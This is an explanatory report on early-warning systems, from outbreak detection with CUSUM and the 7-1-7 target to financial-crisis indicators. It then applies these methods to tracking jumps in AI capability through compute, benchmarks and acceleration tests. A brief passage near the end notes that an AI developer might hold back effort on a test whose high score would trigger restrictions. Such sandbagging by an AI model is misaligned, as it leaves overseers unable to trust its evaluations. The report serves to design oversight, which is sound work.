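A common answer is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It adds up small excesses over the expected count, so that several slightly high days in a row can trigger an alarm even if no single day would. *Outbreak detection and evaluation of a school-based influenza-like-illness syndromic surveillance in Tianjin* uses this formula:

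Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − (μ + kσ)) / σ)

Here xₜ is the count on day t, μ is the expected count and σ its standard deviation. The allowance k is the number of standard deviations above the expected count that the rule ignores. Because the sum cannot fall below zero, a quiet month does not build up a negative total that would hide the next outbreak. The alarm goes off when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h, which was 2 in Tianjin.

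Suppose a clinic normally sees 10 cases a day with a standard deviation of 2, and k is 0.5. A day with x cases then adds (x − 11) / 2 to the sum. In this invented series, an outbreak starts on day 7 and raises the average to 13 cases a day.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10 | 13 | 14 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
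| Change | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5 |

With a threshold of 2, the clinic gets a false alarm on day 3 and a true one on day 9. Raising the threshold to 4 removes the false alarm but delays the true one to day 11. If the clinic had waited for a single day three standard deviations above normal (16 cases), it would have had no alarm.

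The same trade-off holds in the long run. If daily counts are independent and normally distributed, a threshold of 2 produces a false alarm about every 39 days and catches an outbreak of this size in 2.7 days on average. A threshold of 4 produces a false alarm about every 340 days and catches the outbreak in 4.7 days. Raising the threshold therefore removes almost nine tenths of the false alarms but adds two days of delay. Real counts vary by weekday and season, so false alarms are usually more common than this.

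The expected count is a weak point because it comes from recent data that may already include the outbreak. The most sensitive version in Tianjin left a two-day gap between the baseline week and the day under test. The gap keeps the first days of a sudden outbreak out of the baseline, but a slow outbreak can still raise it.

*Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* shows how to compare detectors fairly. The researchers set seven versions of CUSUM to the same false-alarm rate and measured how long each took to detect outbreaks. They found no significant difference in speed when they counted only the outbreaks each version caught, but they did find significant differences when they also counted each missed outbreak as a delay equal to its full duration. A detector that misses difficult outbreaks can appear fast if those outbreaks are left out of its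 average delay.

### The 7-1-7 target

The 7-1-7 target, which public health researchers proposed in 2021, allows 7 days to detect an outbreak after it emerges, 1 day to notify the responsible health authority, and another 7 days to complete seven early response actions. These actions include sending an investigation team, confirming the cause in a laboratory and starting infection control. An outbreak that doubles every five days would still grow eightfold in the 15 days allowed.

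*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 health events from 2018 to 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda.

| Stage | Target | Median | Events that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 7 days | 6 days | 22 (54%) |
| Notify | 1 day | 0 days | 29 (71%) |
| Respond | 7 days | 8 days | 20 (49%) |
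| All three | | | 11 (27%) |

Nearly three quarters of the events missed at least one target, even though the medians look respectable. The slowest detection took 157 days. Authorities began some response within a day in 80% of the events, but finishing all seven actions was much harder.

Officials from each country also listed what had delayed them. Most obstacles to detection were in clinics and communities, and the most frequent was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Notification stalled most often at the district or state level, typically because whoever detected the event did not tell the right authority. The main obstacle to response was a lack of money, followed by problems with laboratory confirmation and shortages of supplies such as vaccines and protective equipment. The lack of money was sometimes inexpensive to fix. A fund that Nigeria set up for early investigations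 cut the median response time from 6 days to 2.

The countries chose the events themselves and assessed their own performance, so the percentages don't represent outbreaks in general. Thailand's figures are less selective because they cover all 1,435 events that met national criteria between January 2024 and June 2025. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* reports that 50% of these events met the full target. Notification was the weakest stage, with 73% of events notified on time.

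### Late detection and late action

Ebola in West Africa and COVID-19 both became disasters, but they lost time at different points.

| | Ebola | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First known illness | December 2013 | Early December 2019 |
| First report to local health officials | 24 January 2014 | 27 December 2019 |
| WHO learns of the outbreak | 23 March 2014 | 31 December 2019 |
| WHO declares an international emergency | 8 August 2014 | 30 January 2020 |
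| Large-scale measures | Sierra Leone and Liberia declare emergencies by 6 August; UN creates a response mission on 19 September | Wuhan locks down on 23 January, Italy on 9 March, the UK on 23 March |

Ebola spread in West Africa for about 12 weeks before anyone identified it. Clinicians had little reason to suspect it, since the region had no history of large Ebola outbreaks and the early symptoms resemble those of malaria or cholera. After this late detection, another 138 days passed between the notification and the WHO's emergency declaration, even though the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières had called the epidemic unprecedented in March and out of control in June. A lull in the spring had encouraged officials to think it was ending. By the time of the declaration, more than 1,700 cases had been reported, and the final death toll exceeded 11,000.

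The WHO heard about COVID-19 at the end of December, within about four weeks of the first known illness. ProMED had circulated a report the night before. Chinese officials did not confirm that the virus spread between people until 20 January, which deprived other countries of valuable information. Italy's national lockdown came 39 days after the WHO declared an emergency, and the UK's came 53 days after. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in 2021 that the WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January and that February had been a lost month. Perfect detection could have given the WHO at most about four more weeks of warning, and many governments took longer than that to decide what to do once the warning came.

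Some acted on the same information much sooner. Taiwan began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December.

### Why governments hesitate to report

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country, are meant to prevent late notification. A government has 48 hours to assess a worrying event and must notify the WHO within 24 hours of finding that it might be an international emergency. An event qualifies if it meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread across borders, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Since the 2005 revision, the WHO may also use reports from unofficial sources and ask a government to verify them.

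The last of the four questions asks about the risk of travel or trade restrictions, which is also the main reason for governments not to report an outbreak. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 to the WHO on 24 November 2021, and within two days several countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Other governments could see that prompt reporting had led to travel bans.

It is hard to measure how often governments delay for this reason. Bahk and colleagues found no significant link between a disease's severity and how slowly officials reported it, but they studied only outbreaks that officials eventually reported. Kluberg and colleagues found that outbreaks were discovered faster after the revised Regulations took effect in 2007, but that the delay before public communication did not change significantly. The faster discovery may have causes other than the Regulations,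 since the improvement was largest when they split the data at 2005 instead of 2007.

Amendments that took effect in September 2025 added a higher alert tier, the "pandemic emergency". The United States rejected the amendments. The new tier applies to an infectious disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. An event must first qualify as an ordinary international emergency, so the tier can help mobilise a larger response but cannot make the first alarm come earlier.

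### From outbreaks to AI

Anyone who reports an AI indicator's lead time should say what the indicator precedes and when its result was available. A benchmark result that appears six weeks after a model's release cannot help a government during those weeks, even if a chart later plots it at the release date.

The 7-1-7 method would transfer well to AI, with different time targets. After each capability jump, reviewers could record when a model first had the capability, when somebody noticed it, when a responsible authority heard about it, and when protective measures were in place. These dates would show whether better tests or faster decisions would save more time. The COVID-19 timeline is a good reason not to assume that better tests would save more.

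Searching hundreds of benchmarks for those that moved before past jumps could pick up chance matches, as Google Flu Trends did. Such matches are even more likely here, because there are far fewer jumps than weeks of flu data. A new indicator should at least beat a simple projection of the existing trend on data its designers have not used. CUSUM would also have to be changed to add up departures from a trend, because AI scores rise even in normal times.

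AI companies can have the same motive as governments to stay silent. A company that discloses a dangerous capability may face a delayed launch or a lawsuit, while a competitor that says less continues as before. This weakens any legal duty to report unless someone can check whether companies comply.

Epidemiologists have several advantages over AI forecasters. Thailand could assess 1,435 events in 18 months, whereas AI has had too few jumps to estimate a typical delay with confidence. A blood test can settle whether a patient has Ebola, but experts may still disagree about a model's capabilities after weeks of testing. Outbreaks also start with a few people in one place, so even a late response can sometimes contain them. A company can release a model to millions of users in a day, so less of the response can safely wait for an alarm.

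## How financial-crisis indicators were chosen and tested

Economists who try to predict financial crises have only a few dozen cases from many countries and several decades, while epidemiologists in a single country can study more than a thousand outbreaks in 18 months. Having so few cases makes the economists' problem more like forecasting jumps in AI capability. Economists have also tested their warning systems on later crises, often with disappointing results.

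### The signals approach

In a currency crisis, investors sell a country's currency, and the central bank either lets the exchange rate fall or spends its foreign reserves to support it. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, proposed a warning system for such crises. It works in four steps:

1. Define the event. They combined the monthly fall in the exchange rate with the monthly loss of reserves, and counted a crisis when the result was more than three standard deviations above its average.
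2. Choose indicators. They picked 15 that economic theory links to crises and that most countries publish monthly, such as exports, share prices and reserves.
3. Set a threshold for each indicator, as a percentile of each country's own history. Credit growth might give a signal whenever it is in the highest 20% of months for that country.
4. Check whether a crisis followed within 24 months of each signal, and keep the threshold that separates signals from noise best.

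The last step sorts every month into one of four groups:

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

The noise-to-signal ratio is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate, which is the share of pre-crisis months with a signal:

noise-to-signal ratio = [B / (B + D)] ÷ [A / (A + C)]

An indicator with a noise-to-signal ratio of 1 is useless because it gives signals as often in quiet times as before crises. Lower ratios are better. Kaminsky later combined the indicators into one index, giving more weight to those with lower ratios, and estimated the probability of a crisis from how often crises had followed each level of the index.

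In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Berg and Pattillo (1999) applied this index to data from 23 countries for May 1995 to December 1996. They counted an alarm whenever the estimated probability of a crisis was above 25%.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 31 | 52 | 83 |
| No alarm | 91 | 286 | 377 |
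| Total | 122 | 338 | 460 |

The false-alarm rate was 52/338, or 15%, and the hit rate was 31/122, or 25%. The noise-to-signal ratio was therefore about 0.61. Precision was 31/83, or 37%, compared with a 27% chance of a crisis in a randomly chosen month.

Dividing the odds of a crisis before an alarm by the ratio gives the odds after it. Here the odds before an alarm were 122 to 338, or 0.36, and dividing by 0.61 gives about 0.60, which matches the 31 true alarms to 52 false ones. If a crisis had followed only 4% of months, an alarm with the same ratio would have raised the probability to 6%.

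An index can also have a low ratio and still miss most pre-crisis months. When Berg and Pattillo counted only probabilities above 50% as alarms, the index gave six alarms, five of them true. The ratio fell to 0.07, but the index missed 117 of the 122 pre-crisis months. Setting a threshold purely to minimise the ratio may therefore produce a system that rarely gives an alarm.

The ratio also does not account for lead time. Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000) point out in *Some Policy Issues Regarding an Early Warning System* that the method gives the same credit for a signal one month before a crisis as for one 12 months before. They therefore recorded separately how early each indicator first gave a signal.

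### Crises the models had not seen

The counts above come from an out-of-sample test, which applies a model to events that its designers did not use to build it. Berg and Pattillo tested whether the models available in late 1996 could have predicted the Asian crisis of 1997, when the currencies of Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia and South Korea collapsed.

Kaminsky's index did best of the three models tested. It beat guessing, although 63% of its alarms were false and it missed three quarters of the pre-crisis months. It also had some success ranking countries by the severity of their crises, explaining 28% of the variation. But throughout 1996 its estimate of the risk was above 30% for Brazil and the Philippines, which went on to have no crisis by its definition, and below 17% for Thailand and Indonesia.

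The other two models did no better than guesswork. One used annual data and counted a crisis only if the exchange rate fell by at least 25% over the year. Because the Asian devaluations came late in 1997, no country had a crisis that year by this definition.

The third model explained 69% of the variation in how badly 20 countries suffered after Mexico's crisis of December 1994, but it used seven fitted coefficients, or about one for every three countries. When Berg and Pattillo used revised data and added three countries, the figure dropped to 44%. For 1997, even the best version of the model explained only 5% of the variation in the country rankings.

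The economist Aaron Tornell published a modified version in 1998. It was fitted only to data from 1994 and 1995, and it predicted the 1997 crises well. But Tornell already knew what had happened in 1997 when he chose the modifications, so this result is weaker evidence than a true out-of-sample test would give. Other researchers later found that it predicted the 1998 crises poorly. Berg and Pattillo conclude that only events that happen after a model is designed test it toughly enough.

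### Why a good fit misled

With many possible indicators and few crises, some indicators will match past crises by chance. Google Flu Trends had the same problem with its 50 million search terms. A researcher can also try different time periods, definitions and combinations until something fits, and readers usually see only the version that worked.

The causes of crises change too. After 1997 many economists concluded that the Asian countries had been vulnerable because they owed too much short-term foreign debt compared with their reserves. *Early Warning System* (Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky, 2000) puts this debt in mid-1997 at 300% of reserves in South Korea, 160% in Indonesia and 107% in Thailand. None of the models Berg and Pattillo tested had included the ratio of short-term debt to reserves. That ratio would still have missed Malaysia's crisis, because it was only 55% there.

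When Berg and Pattillo repeated the original study on the same countries and years, they found only eight of the 15 indicators informative, compared with 12 in the published version. They also failed to match 14 of the original study's 76 crisis dates. They suspect that revisions to official statistics caused part of the difference.

The IMF reports that the models still outperformed credit ratings and bond spreads (the extra interest that investors demand from risky borrowers). Rating agencies didn't downgrade the Asian crisis countries until 1997. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, found that a similar system showed weaknesses in the Asian economies months before July 1997, but frequently missed crises or gave false alarms. She recommends using such systems as a diagnostic tool alongside ordinary study of each country, which seems appropriate given a precision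 of 37%.

Banking crises are even harder to predict. Reinhart and colleagues had data on 87 currency crises but only 29 banking crises. A signal from their best monthly indicator, an overvalued exchange rate, raised the probability of a currency crisis by 35 percentage points and of a banking crisis by 14. They suggest this is because patterns are harder to find in a small sample and because it takes judgement to say when a bank's troubles have become a crisis.

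Indicators also did poorly at explaining the global crisis of 2008. Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, tried to explain why some of 107 countries suffered more than others. This was easier than forecasting, because they already knew when the crisis had happened. They examined over 60 possible causes, using data from 2006 or earlier. Only the rise in share prices before the crisis was reliably linked to its severity. House prices and the quality of regulation were not. In an update, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis*, Rose and Spiegel (2011) again found few clear indicators.

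Rose and Spiegel offer three explanations. The causes may have differed between countries, a shock may have hit the whole world at once, or the crisis may have spread from one country, probably the United States. Their model left out links between countries, so it could not have detected this kind of contagion.

### The credit-to-GDP gap

Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, had more success with a single indicator. The credit-to-GDP gap is the total debt of households and non-financial businesses as a percentage of GDP, minus the long-run trend of that percentage. If debt is 150% of GDP and the trend is 140%, the gap is 10 points. An OECD presentation describes the gap as the most reliable single early-warning indicator of systemic crises. It usually widens for several years before a banking crisis, which gives regulators time to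 act but little idea of when the crisis will start.

The result depends on how economists calculate the trend. They use a Hodrick–Prescott filter, which finds the trend τ that minimises

Σ(yₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ[(τₜ − τₜ₋₁) − (τₜ₋₁ − τₜ₋₂)]²

where y is the credit-to-GDP ratio. The first sum keeps the trend close to the data, and the second keeps it from bending. A larger λ makes the trend straighter. Economists normally set λ to 1,600 for quarterly data, but use 400,000 for the credit gap. They also use a one-sided version of the filter, which relies only on data up to the quarter in question, as a regulator at the time would have had to do.

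Such a slow-moving trend stays high long after a boom ends. Suppose a boom and bust leave the trend at 160% of GDP while actual debt falls to 130%. If the trend stayed there, debt could grow by 30 points of GDP before the gap reached zero. Many countries have had large negative gaps since 2008, and most of those that tightened their rules in response to rising credit seem to have relied on other evidence.

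The λ value of 400,000 was based on a short history, using data on G20 and OECD countries between 1980 and 2009 (Kauko and Tölö, 2020). In *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap*, Kauko and Tölö (2019) used almost 150 years of data from 15 countries and found that a much lower value worked best. The gain from a better filter may be small, perhaps one fewer wrong call in ten years.

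In *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis discuss other criticisms, including doubts about how well the gap works in emerging economies. They accept that many of these criticisms have merit, but think some critics misunderstand what regulators use the gap for.

### Comparing indicators at every threshold

The share of correct predictions is a poor way to compare indicators of rare events. The Chicago Fed, part of the US central bank, notes that a forecaster who always predicted no recession would have been right in 88% of months since 1971.

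Economists instead use the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. They try every threshold and plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. The curve runs from 0% on both axes, where the threshold is too high to trigger any alarms, to 100% on both, where it is so low that the alarm is constant. A useless indicator produces a straight diagonal line, and a better indicator produces a curve that bows above it.

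The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen pre-crisis period has a higher indicator value than a randomly chosen quiet one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Berg and Pattillo's two alarm levels give two points on the curve, one with a hit rate of 4% and a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, and the other with a hit rate of 25% and a false-alarm rate of 15%. Connecting these points and the two ends of the curve with straight lines gives an area of about 0.55. This is a rough estimate, but it shows that the index was little better than chance.

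The area under the curve is useful for choosing between indicators before setting a threshold. It doesn't measure precision, because it doesn't depend on how rare crises are. It also includes thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that gives an alarm in half of all quiet months. Choosing a point on the curve requires a separate judgement about how much harm misses and false alarms do.

### How predictable banking crises are

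*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest evidence that banking crises are predictable. It covers 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. Fast credit growth alone was a weak signal. Even a very large increase (two standard deviations) raised the probability of a crisis within three years by only about 11 percentage points. The risk was much higher when asset prices had also risen quickly.

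They say a country is in the "R-zone", or red zone, if credit growth over the past three years is in the top fifth of their sample and growth in asset prices is in the top third. The business R-zone combines business debt with share prices, and the household R-zone combines household debt with house prices. The table compares R-zone years with years in which both measures were in the middle of their range.

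| Probability of a crisis within | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business R-zone | 13% | 27% | 45% | 48% |
| Middle of the range, business | 5% | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| Household R-zone | 14% | 26% | 37% | 41% |
| Middle of the range, household | 3% | 3% | 3% | 7% |

A country in either zone had roughly a 40% chance of a crisis within three years, compared with about 7% in normal times. The United States was in the household R-zone from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. A regulator who had correctly raised the alarm in 2002 would have seemed mistaken for five years.

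Greenwood and colleagues also found that overheating abroad helps predict a crisis at home. In 2007 Germany was nowhere near either R-zone, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in each. With overheating abroad included, the model's estimate of Germany's risk of a crisis within three years was 37%, and Germany had a crisis in 2008. This may partly explain why Rose and Spiegel, who looked only at conditions within each country, found so little.

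The results were similar when the researchers set the cutoffs using only earlier data, and when they ended the analysis before 2008, which suggests that the indicator does more than fit the past. Other economists had also proposed the combination of credit and asset prices in 2002, so the 2008 crisis was a real test of the basic idea, and it passed. The exact percentages are less certain. The 45% figure is based on about 75 country-years, some of which are consecutive years of the same boom. Sweden, for example, was in the business R-zone from 1987 to 1989.

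The R-zone also missed many crises, as only 64% of those in the sample began within three years after an R-zone year. Financial crises are predictable in the sense that economists can identify periods of unusually high risk, but most R-zone years did not lead to a crisis within three years.

### Signals that need no past crises

Some researchers look for generic signs that a system is near a tipping point, which would not have to be learned from past crises. As some systems approach such a point, they recover more slowly from small shocks. Their fluctuations get larger (rising variance), and each value becomes more like the one before it (rising autocorrelation). In the simplest model, a fraction φ of each disturbance survives to the next period, and the variance is proportional to 1/(1 − φ²), so raising φ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the variance about four times as large. Detecting these changes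 requires a long series of frequent, consistent measurements. With 25 observations and a true autocorrelation of 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.17, so an apparent rise to 0.7 could easily be chance. The method also gives false alarms when the shocks get larger or last longer, and it gives no warning if one large shock pushes the system past the tipping point.

### When people react to the warning

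A forecast can affect a financial crisis, unlike a tsunami, because investors and governments can read it and change their behaviour. Berg and Pattillo note that a successful indicator may stop working after publication because governments or lenders act on it. If investors all start watching one indicator, a bad reading could also cause a crisis that would not otherwise have occurred.

People may also change their behavior to avoid a rule based on a measurement. Rose and Spiegel describe how earlier international banking rules required less capital for loans that banks had packaged into securities, which encouraged banks to move loans off their balance sheets. An indicator that tracked only the loans that remained there would have made banks look safer than they were.

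A warning also looks false when governments act on it and prevent the crisis. Suppose five of ten warnings would have come before crises if nobody had reacted. If governments prevent three of those crises, the record will show only two crises after ten warnings, and the warnings' precision will appear to be 20% instead of 50%. A critic could then use the record to argue for ignoring the next warning.

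This problem has no complete solution, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the action. Recording every warning and the response to it helps, because researchers can then compare places that acted on a warning with places that had a similar warning and did nothing, although the places that acted may have differed in other ways.

### A buffer for normal times

Basel III, the set of international banking rules agreed after 2008, allows regulators to require a countercyclical capital buffer and uses the credit gap as a guide for setting it. The buffer is extra funding from shareholders that can absorb a bank's losses. Regulators raise the requirement during a credit boom and lower it in a downturn so that banks can keep lending despite losses.

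SEACEN, a research and training centre for Asian central banks, describes the standard formula for the buffer. The buffer starts when the credit gap passes 2 points and rises linearly to a maximum of 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets when the gap is 10 points. A gap of 6 points, for example, calls for a buffer of 1.25%. The formula is a guide, and regulators can use their own judgement.

Banks usually get up to a year to meet a higher requirement. When a crisis followed an R-zone year within three years, it came within the first year in about a third of cases. A regulator who waited for an R-zone year before acting might therefore have been too late. Regulators who responded to the first year of a long boom would have had more time, but they would have had to defend an expensive measure while the economy was doing well.

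The buffer does not help against a shock unrelated to credit. A pandemic caused the 2020 recession, and countries whose buffer was at zero had nothing to release. Regulators in several countries, including the UK, have therefore moved towards a buffer that banks hold in normal times. Holding it is costly even in years without a crisis, but the protection no longer depends on a forecast.

### With only a handful of past jumps

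AI forecasters have even fewer events to learn from than economists do. If an analyst tested 100 useless indicators, each with a 50% chance of giving a signal before any given capability jump, about three would have a perfect record over five past jumps (100 divided by 2⁵). Reinhart and colleagues studied 29 banking crises. With that many events, the chance of even one perfect record among the 100 indicators would be less than one in a million.

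Adding benchmarks does not solve this problem. If one new model raises scores on ten benchmarks, that is still one event, just as three R-zone years in Sweden were part of one boom. With so few events, an AI warning system should use a few indicators with a plausible causal link to the jump, and as few fitted parameters as possible.

Designers should still run a hindcast, which applies a method to past data using only what was known at each date. They would need the original scores, because new results can change old scores on measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. A hindcast can also mislead if its designers already know when the jumps came. A better test is to publish the indicator, the threshold and the definition of a jump now, then check the indicator against later events. Designers should choose the definition carefully, given the model that recorded no Asian crisis in 1997.

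AI companies can react to an indicator, as banks can. If a regulator monitors one benchmark, a company might train its models to do well on similar tasks, or hold back effort on a test where a high score would trigger restrictions. Keeping test questions private and occasionally changing the benchmark would make this harder, but each change shortens the record available for testing the indicator.

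If a company heeds a warning by adding safeguards and no harm follows, testers can often still check whether the model gained the dangerous capability. This gives AI forecasters an advantage over people who forecast financial crises. AI forecasters should therefore judge a capability warning by whether the capability arrived, and record separately whether it caused harm. The protective measures that take longest to set up should be in place before any warning, like the buffer that banks hold in normal times.

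## Signals that can be seen from outside AI companies

Most people who monitor AI can't compel companies to disclose information, so they depend on what companies, investors and independent testers publish. Some of this information appears years before a new model is released, and some only after customers have started paying for the model. Earlier information generally reveals less about what the model will be able to do.

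| Signal | When it changes | How long until outsiders see it |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, chips and data centres | Months to years before the models that use them | About five to seven weeks after a quarter ends |
| Training compute | Months before a model's release | Often never published, so outsiders estimate it after release |
| Benchmark scores | When someone tests the model | Usually at release or in the following weeks |
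| Forecasts | When forecasters learn something new | Days to months, depending on the survey |
| Use and revenue | After release | Weeks to months |

### Chips, buildings and money

Data centres take so long to build that outsiders can see some of the hardware for future models about two years ahead. By early November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis had traced 70% of the US data-centre additions planned for 2028 to 13 states (Linford, 2026, *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races*). But plans can fall through. That same week, voters approved about 38 of 44 proposed limits on data centres, and Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect 45% of planned US capacity (Linford, 2026, *AI data center limits pass as voters reshape the buildout*).

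Chip shipments are firmer evidence because the hardware already exists. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, includes an estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs (Google's AI chips) in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips are also more powerful, so counting chips alone would miss about a third of the growth. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the same quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures came out five and seven weeks after the quarter ended, but the delay hardly matters because companies will use the hardware for years.

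Hardware figures don't show whether a company is using its chips to train a new model, run experiments or serve customers. Raw computing power is also an incomplete measure, since running AI agents depends on memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

The figures are more useful for ruling out some kinds of jump. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A developer with only sites like Horinger is unlikely to produce a jump that needs one enormous training run, although it could still find a better method.

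### Training compute

Training compute is the number of calculations that go into training a model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, relate it to capability with this equation:

C = k ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability on a scale derived from benchmarks, F is its training compute, k is the gain from extra compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. The estimate of k, based on three generations of Meta's Llama models, is 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability. The best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year, so that gain equals roughly eight months of ordinary progress.

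This could give warning of a step if outsiders knew F in time, but for the newest models they usually have to guess it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd inferred from a fivefold rise in price that Claude Mythos Preview was about five times larger than earlier models. On Anthropic's own capabilities index, the model represented about six months of progress in two months. If training compute also rose fivefold, the equation gives a gain of 0.27 units, or about six months of progress, so one unusually large training run could account for the whole step. This calculation is rough because k comes from much older models. Todd also thinks a large training run or a fluke is a more plausible explanation than a lasting acceleration.

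Better methods can raise capability with no increase in compute. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year, though their range runs from no reduction to 50-fold. By their central estimate, models would still gain 0.3 units a year if compute stayed constant, which is more than half of the total pace. Someone who tracked only compute would not anticipate this gain.

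### Benchmark scores on a single scale

Benchmark scores are the earliest public measure of what a model can do, but companies decide when to announce them. In Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, suggests that companies publish their highest internal scores at fixed intervals, such as every three months, which would limit the delay to that interval.

To compare models that took different tests, Ho and colleagues use this equation:

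score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

They fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Benchmarks can be compared when some of the same models were tested on them, much as two exams can be compared when some students sit both. Adding the same amount to every C and D would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so the researchers fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach with different units.

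OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points when it came out in autumn 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. A single score can hide large differences between skills. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where it was behind Claude Fable 5.1. At 14 points a year, the six-point gap equals about five months of progress, so the software score is worth watching separately for anyone worried about AI R&D automation.

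Scores may give better warning of a capability's spread than of its first appearance. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, performs about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. If that gap holds, defenders who see a new hacking skill in a closed model have about six months before others can run something similar without the company's safeguards.

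### Testing for an acceleration

Ho and colleagues also tested whether their scale could reveal an acceleration soon after it began. Real data contain too few accelerations for this, so they simulated some. Capability in the simulation follows two straight lines that meet at time T:

before T: C = C₀ + rt

after T: C = C₀ + rT + Nr(t − T)

C₀ is the starting capability, r is the normal yearly gain and N is the size of the acceleration, so N = 2 means the pace doubles. In a typical run, the researchers placed 600 models at random dates over ten years and added random noise to their capabilities. They created 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily throughout. They tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores close to 0% or 100%.

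The test used only the simulated scores. It estimated each model's capability from them, selected the models at the frontier, and fitted a line with one bend, placed at the date that best matched the data. It raised an alarm if the ratio of the slope after the bend to the slope before it exceeded a threshold.

Under moderate noise, the test detected a doubled pace within two to three months when every model accelerated. A fourfold or eightfold acceleration took almost as long to detect. Noise affected detection time much more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising noise from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

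The two to three months start when the models that outsiders can test begin to improve faster. If a company uses its models internally for several months before release, those months are added to the two to three.

The researchers then simulated histories with no acceleration. The test still found an acceleration in 38% of them on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. This is probably because the test can put the bend wherever it fits best. When the bend is near the end of the data, only a handful of models determine the later slope, and two or three unusually good ones can make the pace appear to have doubled. Ho and colleagues recommend using the test only to flag possible accelerations for further study, and suggest methods designed for continuous monitoring might do better. CUSUM, which epidemiologists use, is one such method.

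On real data, the test identified the acceleration of April 2024, when the new pace was 1.95 times the old one. The researchers consider this change real, but it would not have triggered their alarm, which they had set at a threshold of 2. A threshold of 1.9 would have caught it but would also produce more false alarms.

### How many alarms would be true

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an acceleration began during the period under study, and that the test catches 90% of accelerations. The 90% is an assumption. In 1,000 such periods, 100 would contain an acceleration and 900 would not.

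| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 90 | 126 | 42% |
| 38% | 90 | 342 | 21% |
| 54% | 90 | 486 | 16% |

At the average false-alarm rate, about four alarms in five would be false. An alarm would still double the estimated chance of an acceleration.

A second signal helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. With the same 90% hit rate and 38% false-alarm rate, it would confirm 81 of the 90 true alarms but only 130 of the 342 false ones, so 38% of the alarms confirmed by both signals would be true. If its false-alarm rate were 14% instead, it would confirm only 48 of the false alarms, and 63% of the confirmed alarms would be true. Waiting for both signals, however, would catch 81% of accelerations instead of 90%.

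A second test is also informative when it raises no alarm. If the first test raises an alarm and a second test of the same quality does not, the chance of an acceleration falls to 4%, lower than the 10% before either test.

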